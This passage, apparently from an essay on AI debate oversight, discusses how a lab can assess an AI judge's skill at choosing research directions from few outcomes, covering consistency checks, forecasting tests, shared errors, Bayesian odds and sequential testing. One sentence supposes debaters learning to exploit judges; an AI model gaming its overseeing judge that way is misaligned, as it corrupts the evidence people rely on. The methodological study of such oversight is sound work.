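If the judge only picks sides, the lab can hold each debate again with the order of the debaters reversed. When the verdict changes, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. So if the judge changes its verdict on a share s of decisions,

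highest possible accuracy = 1 − s/2

A judge that changes its answer on 60% of decisions can't be right more than 70% of the time on average, and the lab can calculate this limit before any outcomes are known.

But a judge that never changes its verdict could still be wrong most of the time. If we took a perfectly consistent judge and swapped the two research directions in every answer it gave, the resulting judge would be just as consistent but wrong wherever the original was right. A lab could also adjust an AI judge's forecasts automatically until they satisfied every rule, and the checks would then provide no information about its skill.

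### One hour of testing

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2024) presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's forecasting accuracy (a correlation of about 0.87). It combines real forecasting questions with tests of cognitive abilities such as using base rates and revising a probability when new evidence arrives. People who scored in the top 20% forecast about as accurately as superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. Two thirds of the superforecasters who took the test scored above the 75th percentile, so a lab that hired only from the top quarter would turn away a third of them.

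People can take the test in an hour, but the lab can't fully score it until the forecasting questions resolve, such as the example in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* about US food prices in May 2024. In that paper, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues analysed forecasts that 1,194 people made over several survey rounds, and used three rounds to predict accuracy in two others held about a month apart. The 75% therefore seems to apply to forecasts a few weeks or months ahead, and there is no evidence that it holds for decisions that take years.

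The cognitive tasks give results at once, but they are less informative alone. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found a correlation of 0.69 between these tasks and accuracy in a pilot with 160 people. In a larger study of 1,147 people, the correlation was about 0.55, so the tasks explained roughly 30% of the variance. Much of the full test's success probably comes from its forecasting questions, which are another kind of quick question.

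Merkle and colleagues also looked for ways to shorten the testing. The full set of pilot tasks took about 103 minutes, but scores on a 17-minute selection still had a correlation of 0.62 with forecasting accuracy. Some of the most informative tasks measured denominator neglect, the tendency to prefer, for example, nine chances in 100 to one chance in ten because nine is the bigger number. Most tasks gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones.

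Other plausible measures predict accuracy much less well. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of the Good Judgment Project, open-mindedness correlated only 0.10 with accuracy, compared with 0.27 for tests of reasoning ability. Irving and colleagues had suggested measuring open-mindedness in judges. Forecasters' ratings of their own expertise did not correlate with accuracy, so the lab shouldn't rely on a judge's opinion of itself.

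All these results come from people. The leading AI models of 2026 would probably get almost every cognitive task right, so the scores wouldn't distinguish between them. A model may also have seen the tasks in training. Among people, good scores are informative because the same abilities help with both the tasks and forecasting, but an AI model could be excellent at short probability puzzles and still have poor judgment about research.

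### When judges share their mistakes

A judge can agree with a strong group, give consistent answers and do well on every test, and still be wrong about which research direction is better. AI judges are particularly at risk of this because developers train many models on similar data.

Suppose the lab scores its judge by how often it agrees with the majority verdict of nine other AI models, each of which is right on 60% of decisions. If the models' errors are independent, the majority is right 73% of the time. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, and a judge that shares those mistakes will agree with it on every decision. Another judge, which is right on 70% of decisions and whose errors are independent of theirs, will agree with the majority on only 54% (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4), so the lab would choose the worse judge.

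Agreement may also come from copying. Dominus describes an AI model whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Those forecasts might be very accurate, but they provide almost no evidence that the model could forecast well without the prices. The lab should therefore collect its judge's answers before the judge sees anyone else's.

It could also use quick questions to measure how often the judge and the group make the same mistakes. If both are right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be wrong on 16% of two-option questions. If they are both wrong on nearly 40%, their agreement on slow decisions is little evidence that either is right. Low overlap on quick questions would be only mildly reassuring, because the models might still share an assumption that matters only for research strategy, such as that future models will reason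 in readable text.

People share assumptions too, but a human group is less likely to share all of an AI judge's errors. The drawback is that the lab might penalise an AI judge for being right about something that people missed.

### Rejecting poor judges

Defenders of these methods can accept all of this and reply that the lab only needs them to reject poor judges with little effort, not to prove that a judge is good. The lab can then save its few resolved decisions for the judges that remain. The evidence supports this more limited use. Proxy scores mainly identified people who made large errors, the cognitive tasks were most informative about weak forecasters, and a judge that often changes its verdict when the debaters swap places can't be very accurate.

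Screening judges before the test could substantially raise the share of passing judges who are skilled. In the earlier example of 100 judges, ten skilled and ninety guessing, about four skilled judges and five unskilled ones passed a ten-decision test. Suppose the lab first uses quick checks that remove two thirds of the guessing judges and one in ten of the skilled ones. On average, about 3.4 skilled judges and 1.6 unskilled ones would then pass the same test, so about two thirds of those who passed would be skilled, instead of fewer than half.

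These rejection rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on the check. Consistency checks are safest because they don't assume that anyone else is right. Proxy scores are riskier, since a judge with an unusual but correct view of a research direction will score badly. If proxy scores removed skilled judges as often as unskilled ones, the lab would have fewer judges to test, and those left would be no more likely to be skilled.

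## What can be learned from a small number of outcomes?

Twenty resolved decisions are too few to prove that a judge is skilled, but they can provide evidence for or against it, and sometimes that evidence is enough to act on. The main danger is overestimating a judge's skill from a good short record.

### Why a judge that passes looks too good

Suppose the imaginary lab has 20 resolved decisions. The test must require at least 15 correct answers to keep the false-positive rate under 5%. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% passes about 13% of the time. When it passes, its measured accuracy is at least 75% and averages 78%, so its edge over chance appears to be 28 percentage points instead of 10. In the 153-decision test described earlier, the same judge passes 80% of the time, and its measured accuracy when it passes averages about 61%.

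*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) showed that people overestimate effects when they pay attention only to significant results from small samples. The average factor by which they overestimate, called the exaggeration ratio, is only 1.12 when a test has 80% power, but it becomes a problem once power falls below 50%. In one of the paper's examples, a study of 2,972 people found that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. Earlier research suggested that the true difference was well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have a 19% chance of pointing in the wrong direction.

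Gelman and Carlin call it a misconception that a significant result is especially impressive when the study had little power. The lab could make the same mistake by reasoning that a judge must be excellent to have passed such a hard test. If it then planned a second test for a judge who is right 75% of the time, the formula would give a sample size of only 23 decisions. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% would pass that test about 24% of the time, so the lab would probably fail to confirm a real edge.

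*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by the psychologist Daniël Lakens and colleagues, questions the usefulness of the exaggeration ratio and recommends other tools, such as calculating the smallest result that could pass. For the lab that is 75%, so it knows in advance that every judge who passes will look at least 75% accurate. Gelman's reply to Lakens (2025), *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, explains that the ratio is mainly for understanding what goes wrong when people select significant results. Both sides agree that such selection inflates estimates.

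### How likely is it that the judge is skilled?

Instead of only passing or failing a judge, the lab can estimate the chance that it is skilled and update that chance after each outcome. Suppose, as in the earlier example of 100 judges, that 10% have a true accuracy of 70% and the rest guess. A skilled judge is 1.4 times as likely as a guessing one to be right (70%/50%), and 0.6 times as likely to be wrong (30%/50%). Bayes' rule then gives

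odds of skill afterwards = odds of skill before × 1.4^(number right) × 0.6^(number wrong)

The odds of skill start at 1 to 9, a 10% chance. Getting seven out of ten right multiplies those odds by about 2.3, which raises the chance to 20%. This is weak evidence because guessing often does as well. *Statistical Inference* (2016), a set of lecture notes, compares coins with the same two probabilities, and the fair coin lands heads at least seven times in 17% of sets of ten flips.

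The answer depends heavily on the starting assumption that 10% of judges are skilled. Throughout the table below, the judge is right 70% of the time, and each column assumes a different starting share of skilled judges.

| Record | 1% skilled | 10% skilled | 50% skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 2% | 20% | 69% |
| 14 of 20 | 5% | 37% | 84% |
| 35 of 50 | 38% | 87% | 98% |

Two reasonable people could see the same 20 outcomes and disagree about whether the judge is probably skilled. If 10% of judges are skilled, a judge who gets 15 of 20 right passes the usual test but has only a 57% chance of being skilled.

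Nobody knows what share of judges are skilled at research strategy, but the lab can raise the share among those it tests by screening them first. The quick checks in the earlier example would raise it from 10% to 23%, and a judge who then got 14 out of 20 right would have a 61% chance of being skilled instead of 37%.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a book on sequential statistics, warns that an analysis like this may convince only the person who chose the starting assumptions. The lab can reduce this problem by reporting how much the record multiplies the odds, which is about 5.2 for 14 out of 20. Anyone who accepts the two hypotheses can then multiply their own starting odds by that number.

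Real judges may fall between the two hypotheses, though. Suppose 10% of judges are right 70% of the time, 30% are right 60% of the time and the other 60% guess. A judge who gets 14 out of 20 right then has a 24% chance of being the first type, 47% of being the second and 28% of being a guesser. The best estimate of the judge's accuracy is about 60%, lower than the 70% in its record. This estimate corrects for exaggeration, but how well it does so depends on the lab's assumptions about judges.

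Outcomes that share a cause provide less evidence of skill than independent ones. If 50 verdicts fall into ten groups of five, and the verdicts in each group are always right or wrong together, then 35 correct verdicts provide only as much evidence as seven out of ten independent ones, and the chance of skill is 20% instead of 87%.

### Checking after every outcome

When outcomes arrive slowly, the lab will want to look at each one as it comes in. If it applies the usual 5% test every time, a judge who is only guessing gets many chances to pass. For example, the judge could pass with five right out of five, seven out of eight or nine out of eleven. Over 20 decisions, a guessing judge would have about a 10% chance of passing at some point, compared with 2% if the lab tested only at the end.

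Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that allows for this. The lab keeps multiplying 1.4 for each right verdict and 0.6 for each wrong one, as in the Bayesian calculation but without the starting odds. It declares the judge skilled if the product reaches an upper limit, declares it a guesser if the product falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits for another outcome. The limits are approximately

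upper limit = power / false-positive rate = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

lower limit = (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate) = 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21

By Wald's approximation, which is slightly too low here, the sequential test takes about 23 decisions on average if the judge's true accuracy is 70% and 15 if the judge is guessing, compared with 37 for the fixed test. If the lab sets up the test for an accuracy of 60% instead, the averages are about 95 for a judge with that accuracy and 66 for one who is guessing, compared with 153 for the fixed test. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

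In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated the savings for a continuous version of the problem. When both kinds of error are equally likely, Wald's test reduces the average sample size by between 36% and 75%. The saving is 41% if each error has a 20% chance, and 51% if each has a 5% chance. When the two error rates are very different, the saving can almost disappear for one of the hypotheses.

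These are averages, and an unlucky test can take longer than the fixed one. The lab also has to choose the two accuracies beforehand. If it tests for 70% and the judge's true accuracy is 60%, the judge will pass only about a third of the time.

A simpler rule drops the lower limit and lets the lab stop whenever it likes. Suppose the lab bets 40% of its money on each of the judge's verdicts at even odds, so its money is multiplied by 1.4 when the judge is right and by 0.6 when it is wrong. The lab can check after every outcome and declare the judge skilled if the money ever reaches 20 times the starting amount. If the judge is guessing, the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching that amount is at most 5%, which caps the false-positive rate. Nine correct verdicts in a row would be enough. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) explains that this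 is Wald's test without a limit for accepting that the judge is guessing.

Tests that allow stopping at any time usually have less power than fixed-sample tests. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report that such tests often need a maximum sample nearly twice as large to match a fixed-sample test's power. In one of their simulations, the fixed-sample test had 90% power and the betting method had 44%.

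Holmes and Walker propose keeping the fixed test and predicting its result. Suppose the lab plans 37 decisions with a pass mark of 24, and the judge has got 22 of the first 28 right. Even if the judge guesses on the last nine, it has a 98% chance of getting at least the two more it needs, so the lab can probably stop. The final pass mark has to be slightly stricter to allow for the early checks. When there was a real effect, the method typically used 20% to 25% fewer observations than the fixed test, and its maximum sample was about 2% larger. It would have stopped after seven months of a 15-month record when applied to old data from a trial of aspirin for stroke patients.

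The lab can also stop early when a judge is sure to fail. Once a judge has been wrong 14 times, it can't get 24 out of 37 right. A guessing judge reaches 14 errors after about 28 decisions on average, and stopping there doesn't raise the false-positive rate.

### Has done better, or will do better?

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) presents a way to compare two forecasters without assuming that their skill is constant. After each outcome, the method gives a range for the average difference between their scores so far. There is a 95% chance that every range contains the true average difference at that time. The lab can therefore stop the comparison as soon as a range excludes zero.

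They applied the method to 25,165 baseball games played between 2010 and 2019. Betting odds predicted the results better than the website FiveThirtyEight did. Their Brier score was lower by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, and the difference became clear after about 10,000 games. The lab could detect a larger difference much sooner, but it will never have thousands of outcomes.

Choe and Ramdas distinguish between showing that one forecaster has done better than another and showing that it will do better. Their method shows only the first, because either forecaster could change. A lab that has just updated its judge or debaters needs another reason to think the old record still applies.

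Slow outcomes cause another problem. The baseball forecasters learned each result before the next game, but the lab makes many decisions before it learns the outcome of the first. Choe and Ramdas have versions of their method for delayed outcomes, but more powerful versions remain difficult to develop. Early results may also be unrepresentative. If successful projects resolve faster than failures, a judge that approves everything will look excellent at first, and the lab could stop the test before the failures arrive.

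### Acting without proof

Choosing between two judges takes far fewer outcomes than proving that one is better. In the earlier example, the judges disagree on 20% of decisions, and the better one is right on three quarters of those. Suppose the lab adopts whichever judge first gets three more of the disagreements right than the other. It will pick the better judge 96% of the time, after an average of about six disagreements, or 28 decisions. If the lab instead fixed the number of disagreements in advance, it would need 11 to be as reliable. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) covers the same problem using a coin that favours either heads or tails by a known amount, and Wald's test is the best possible test in that case.

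The lab needed 122 decisions for the earlier test because it wanted evidence that the judges were not equally good. If they are equally good, the new rule will still pick one, but the choice does no harm unless one judge costs more to use.

The lab can use similar reasoning to decide whether to follow a judge's advice. Suppose 10% of judges are skilled, meaning they are right 70% of the time, and the rest are guessing. A judge that gets 14 out of 20 right then has a 37% chance of being skilled, so it has a 57.3% chance of being right about the next decision. If the better of two directions is worth $1 million more than the worse one, following the judge is worth about $73,000 more on average than tossing a coin. That is well above the $10,000 cost of a debate, even though the judge is probably unskilled.

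But if the head of research is right 60% of the time, following the judge instead would lose about $27,000 per decision. The calculation also assumes that unskilled judges are only guessing. If some are worse than guessing, perhaps because debaters have learned to exploit them, the expected benefit could be zero or negative.

Mistakes that are costly or hard to reverse require more confidence. Suppose the judge advises the lab to close its interpretability team. Closing it would gain $1 million if the judge is right and lose $3 million if the judge is wrong, because the lab couldn't hire the same people again. The lab should follow the advice only if

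chance that the judge is right > loss if wrong / (gain if right + loss if wrong)

which is 75% here. At 57.3%, closing the team would lose about $700,000 on average. Even certainty that the judge is 70% accurate would not be enough.

The lab could also reduce the loss from a mistake by making the decision easier to reverse, which may be more practical than waiting years for a better record. If it lent the team to another project for six months and could bring it back, the loss might fall to $1.2 million. The judge would then need only a 55% chance of being right, and the lab should take its advice.

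### Getting more from each decision

The judge's probabilities contain information that a count of right and wrong verdicts omits. Suppose we compare the hypothesis that the judge's probabilities are correct with the hypothesis that every outcome is a coin toss. If the judge gives a project a 90% chance of success and it succeeds, the odds in favor of the first hypothesis are multiplied by 1.8 (90%/50%). If the judge gave it only 55%, they are multiplied by 1.1. If the judge says 90% and the project fails, the odds fall to a fifth of what they were. The lab must record the probabilities before the outcome, because otherwise the judge could later claim to have been more confident in the successes.

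It must also record what counts as success. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Some of their own questions failed, and in a small sample one ambiguous outcome can change the scores. When they changed the answer for one disputed case, the border between China and India, both experts' and non-experts' Brier scores for 25-year border forecasts rose from .15 to .17.

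Grading the steps of an argument provides more outcomes per decision. The debate about interpretability tools might depend on whether the tools find a planted fault, whether they work on a larger model and whether they stay within a computing budget. Ten decisions with five such steps each would give 50 outcomes. If the correlation between results within a decision is 0.3, those 50 provide about as much information as 23 independent outcomes. However, they measure how well the judge evaluates individual steps, and a judge who does that well may still misjudge how much each step matters.

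Steps can also show where a forecaster went wrong. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people who in 1997 both gave an 18% chance that North Korea would have nuclear weapons within ten years. One thought the regime had a 20% chance of surviving, and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it did. The other reversed the two numbers. The regime survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so their overall forecasts were equally poor, but the first person was right about the weapons programme and the second about the regime. A lab could use such results to decide which judge to consult on each kind of question.

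### Choosing at random between close options

When the judge rates two options as nearly tied, the lab can toss a coin to choose between them, so that it sometimes sees how the judge's second choice turns out. If the judge gives its favourite a 52% chance of being better, and the better option is worth $1 million more, tossing a coin costs only $20,000 on average compared with following the judge. The lab should not tell the research team which option the judge preferred, since people may work harder on the favourite.

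This makes the comparison fairer but no less noisy. In near-ties, even an excellent judge does barely better than chance. The lab would need almost 3,900 decisions to confirm a true accuracy of 52%.

A lab could learn more from decisions on which the judge and the head of research disagree but neither is confident. If the lab flips a coin to choose whom to follow, it can later compare the success rates of the projects each one chose. But detecting a 10-point difference would take hundreds of projects, so a few years of random choices would provide only weak evidence. The lab shouldn't randomise when one option risks serious or irreversible harm.

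### Agreeing in advance what would change your mind

People can explain away almost any short record, since sceptics can attribute a judge's successes to easy questions and supporters can attribute its failures to bad luck. Tetlock and colleagues saw the same problem in the dispute over long-range forecasting. They proposed that rival camps design studies together and agree beforehand how much each possible result should change their views.

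Each side first has to explain the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction, and then both state what they expect. For example, sceptics might give a 10% chance that experts will have a clear advantage in forecasts more than 25 years ahead, while their opponents give it 50%. If the advantage appears, the odds that the opponents are right should increase fivefold. Each side also picks tough but fair questions for the other, so that neither can choose only convenient ones.

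The lab could do this with its head of research, who thinks there is a 10% chance that the judge is skilled, and its debate team, who put the chance at 60%. They agree to use the factors of 1.4 and 0.6. If the judge got seven out of ten right, their estimates would rise to 20% and 77%. With 35 right out of 50, they would rise to 87% and 99%. If the judge got only four of the first ten right, the debate team would have to lower its estimate from 60% to 21%.

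Tetlock and colleagues propose that outside reviewers score each camp on how readily it dismisses unwelcome results and how well it turns objections into new tests. They admit that these scores are subjective, and that one reviewer may see dogmatism where another sees a reasonable defence. They expect reviewers to agree mainly about extreme cases. This arrangement makes people more likely to learn from the few outcomes they have, although it doesn't add any.

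### Learning from one case

Some decisions are so unusual that the lab may never face another like them. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) discusses two ways organisations learn from rare events, by experiencing them more richly and by simulating experience.

If the interpretability project fails, the lab could study why instead of just recording one wrong verdict. It could check which of each debater's predictions came true, when the first warning signs appeared, and whether the judge had noticed the argument that turned out to matter. It could also simulate the decision with different budgets or research results to see whether the judge responds sensibly. The lab could run thousands of simulations, but the results would be only as realistic as its assumptions about how research works.

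If a panel of researchers or another AI model decides whether the judge reasoned well, the lab has to validate that second judge too. The second judge may be misled by the same arguments as the first. It may also rate reasoning more highly when it led to a success, so the lab should hide the outcome from it.

The lab can partly avoid this problem by looking for errors that anyone can check. If the judge relied on an invented quotation, made an arithmetic mistake or ignored a budget limit, one case is enough to show a fault. The lab can then look for the same fault in other debates without waiting for their outcomes. Finding no errors in one decision is much weaker evidence of skill, because the judge may have reasoned carefully from a false assumption that the reviewers share.
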